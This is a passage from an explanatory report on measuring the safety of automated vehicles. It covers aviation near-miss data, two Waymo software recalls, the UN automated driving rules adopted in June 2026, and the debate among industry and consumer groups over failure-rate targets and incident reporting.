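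Aviation has the near-miss problem too. A Flight Safety Foundation study of go-arounds found that 3 to 4% of approaches are unstable, and that crews continue about 97% of these to a landing, nearly always safely. An airline with 100,000 approaches a year would therefore record over 3,000 unstable ones and probably no accident. The count is still useful because investigators have repeatedly found unstable approaches before runway accidents, which gives the measure a causal link to accidents that a new indicator for cars does not yet have.

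Measurement is also easier for aircraft. An exceedance usually concerns the aircraft's own speed, height or attitude, which its instruments measure well. Many rules for cars concern other road users, and a monitor for those rules may make the same errors as the perception system it is checking.

### Two recalls

In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 cars because they could hit gates, chains and similar barriers. There had been 16 such collisions by the end of 2024, none with injuries. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had opened an investigation a year before the recall, when only some of these collisions were known. Waymo had already installed a fix in its fleet when it filed the recall.

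Waymo had covered roughly 50 million driverless miles by then, so the 16 collisions amount to one in about 3 million miles. They would have barely changed the total crash rate and would not have appeared in the injury figures at all. Grouping crashes by cause revealed them. The rate is also high enough to make checking the correction feasible. By the rule of three, about 9.4 million miles without such a collision would show that the rate had dropped, and the fleet covers that distance in 17 days at its spring 2026 pace.

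Waymo issued another recall in December 2025, after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 cases using cameras on the buses, and it reported more after a software update. A monitor that relies on the car's own perception can miss such violations, because the rule counts as satisfied whenever the car fails to recognise that the bus has stopped for children. Checking a fleet therefore requires data from outside sources and a new count of violations after each correction.

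### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN vehicle forum voted for two matching sets of rules on automated driving, which differ in legal effect. One of them, *Global Technical Regulation No. 26*, falls under a 1998 agreement. Twelve parties to that agreement, including the United States, China and the EU, voted by consensus to enter it in the Global Registry the same day, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The regulation has no worldwide starting date for manufacturers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party begins its own national process to incorporate all or part of it, and may decide that it cannot.

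UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July. The regulation takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) also gives a January date. UN News gives "roughly one month", which fits neither set of rules.

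The rules set requirements for both the vehicle and the company. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) summarises the main parts, and comments on the January draft quote some of the clauses. The table separates what the rules specify from what they leave open.

| Part | Fixed | Left to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Level of safety | At least that of a competent and careful human driver, without unreasonable risk | How to define that driver and measure equivalence |
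| Safety management system | Audited processes for managing risk over the whole life of the system | Much of the method |
| Testing | Simulation, test track and real roads, with evidence that the tests are credible | How many scenarios and miles are enough |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence | Numerical targets and thresholds |
| Data storage | Images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after a trigger | |
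| In-service monitoring and reporting | Prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on critical and significant ones, and periodic reports on trends | Its own safety indicators; for buses and larger lorries, the change in speed that counts as critical |

The seven seconds come from a correction to the draft UN Regulation that GlobalAutoRegs records and the working group later accepted. In Tempe, Uber's system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so seven seconds of images would have covered everything from detection to impact. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* compares the storage system to an aircraft's "black box". The recordings help investigators reconstruct an event, but because they are made only around triggers, they lack the uneventful encounters needed to calculate a failure rate.

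GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal to clarify the reporting thresholds, would let makers of buses and larger lorries choose their own speed-change threshold, because the UN rules on crash recorders for those vehicles give no representative value. Two lorry makers could therefore report different numbers of critical occurrences from identical crashes.

### Should the rules contain a failure rate?

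The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, but a manufacturer may use a different one if it can justify it. The UN rules rely on the safety case instead of what Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls a single "bright-line performance metric".

There are good reasons to leave the number open. Human crash rates vary greatly between motorways and city centres, so a single limit would be lax in some places and unreachable in others. A manufacturer could not demonstrate 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour by driving before launch, because that would take 30 million hours without a death. Whether a company was judged to meet a fixed limit would therefore depend mostly on how well it argued. The car industry's associations also told the UN forum that the safety-case approach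 leaves room for innovation.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers in the United States, supported adoption but objected that nobody can currently quantify a "competent and careful human driver". It warned that testing without a defined end could become an unlimited obligation. It also called the clause that driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions" unachievable, and preferred a standard of unreasonable risk. That standard has no number either, so it would be less absolute but no easier to measure.

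Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, also considers the comparison with a human driver insufficient without objective criteria. It wants independent assessment, because otherwise the manufacturer alone would decide whether its system is safe enough. The Alliance, by contrast, opposes pre-launch review in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and argues that no authority has the technical capacity for it.

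The two also disagree about reporting. The Alliance points out that a threshold based on medical attention could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. It adds that an automated car with minor sensor damage can need a tow after a bump that an ordinary car would drive away from. Counting towed vehicles would therefore make the automated fleet look worse than it is when compared with human drivers. The Alliance proposes using the thresholds in NHTSA's existing order on crash reporting. If manufacturers also recorded the change in speed, analysts could compare crashes of equal force.

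Consumer Reports asks for the miles driven with the system engaged, and for a note of whether the car was outside its ODD. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) also wants companies to publish near misses and traffic violations. The mileage is the most useful, since a regulator who receives 31 reports cannot calculate a rate without it. Even without a failure rate, the rules could require each manufacturer to state its own limits before launch and then report the counts and hours needed to test them.

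In October 2026, the European Commission proposed amendments that would add leading safety indicators, measurable definitions of reportable occurrences, and a formal process for acting on fleet findings through corrective action and a review of the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That month, Britain also listed defects in the existing text, including a logically inconsistent definition of "critical occurrence" and missing units in the reporting templates. Guidance for manufacturers and authorities on applying the rules is due for possible adoption in March 2027, about two months after UN Regulation No. 185 is expected to take effect, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).
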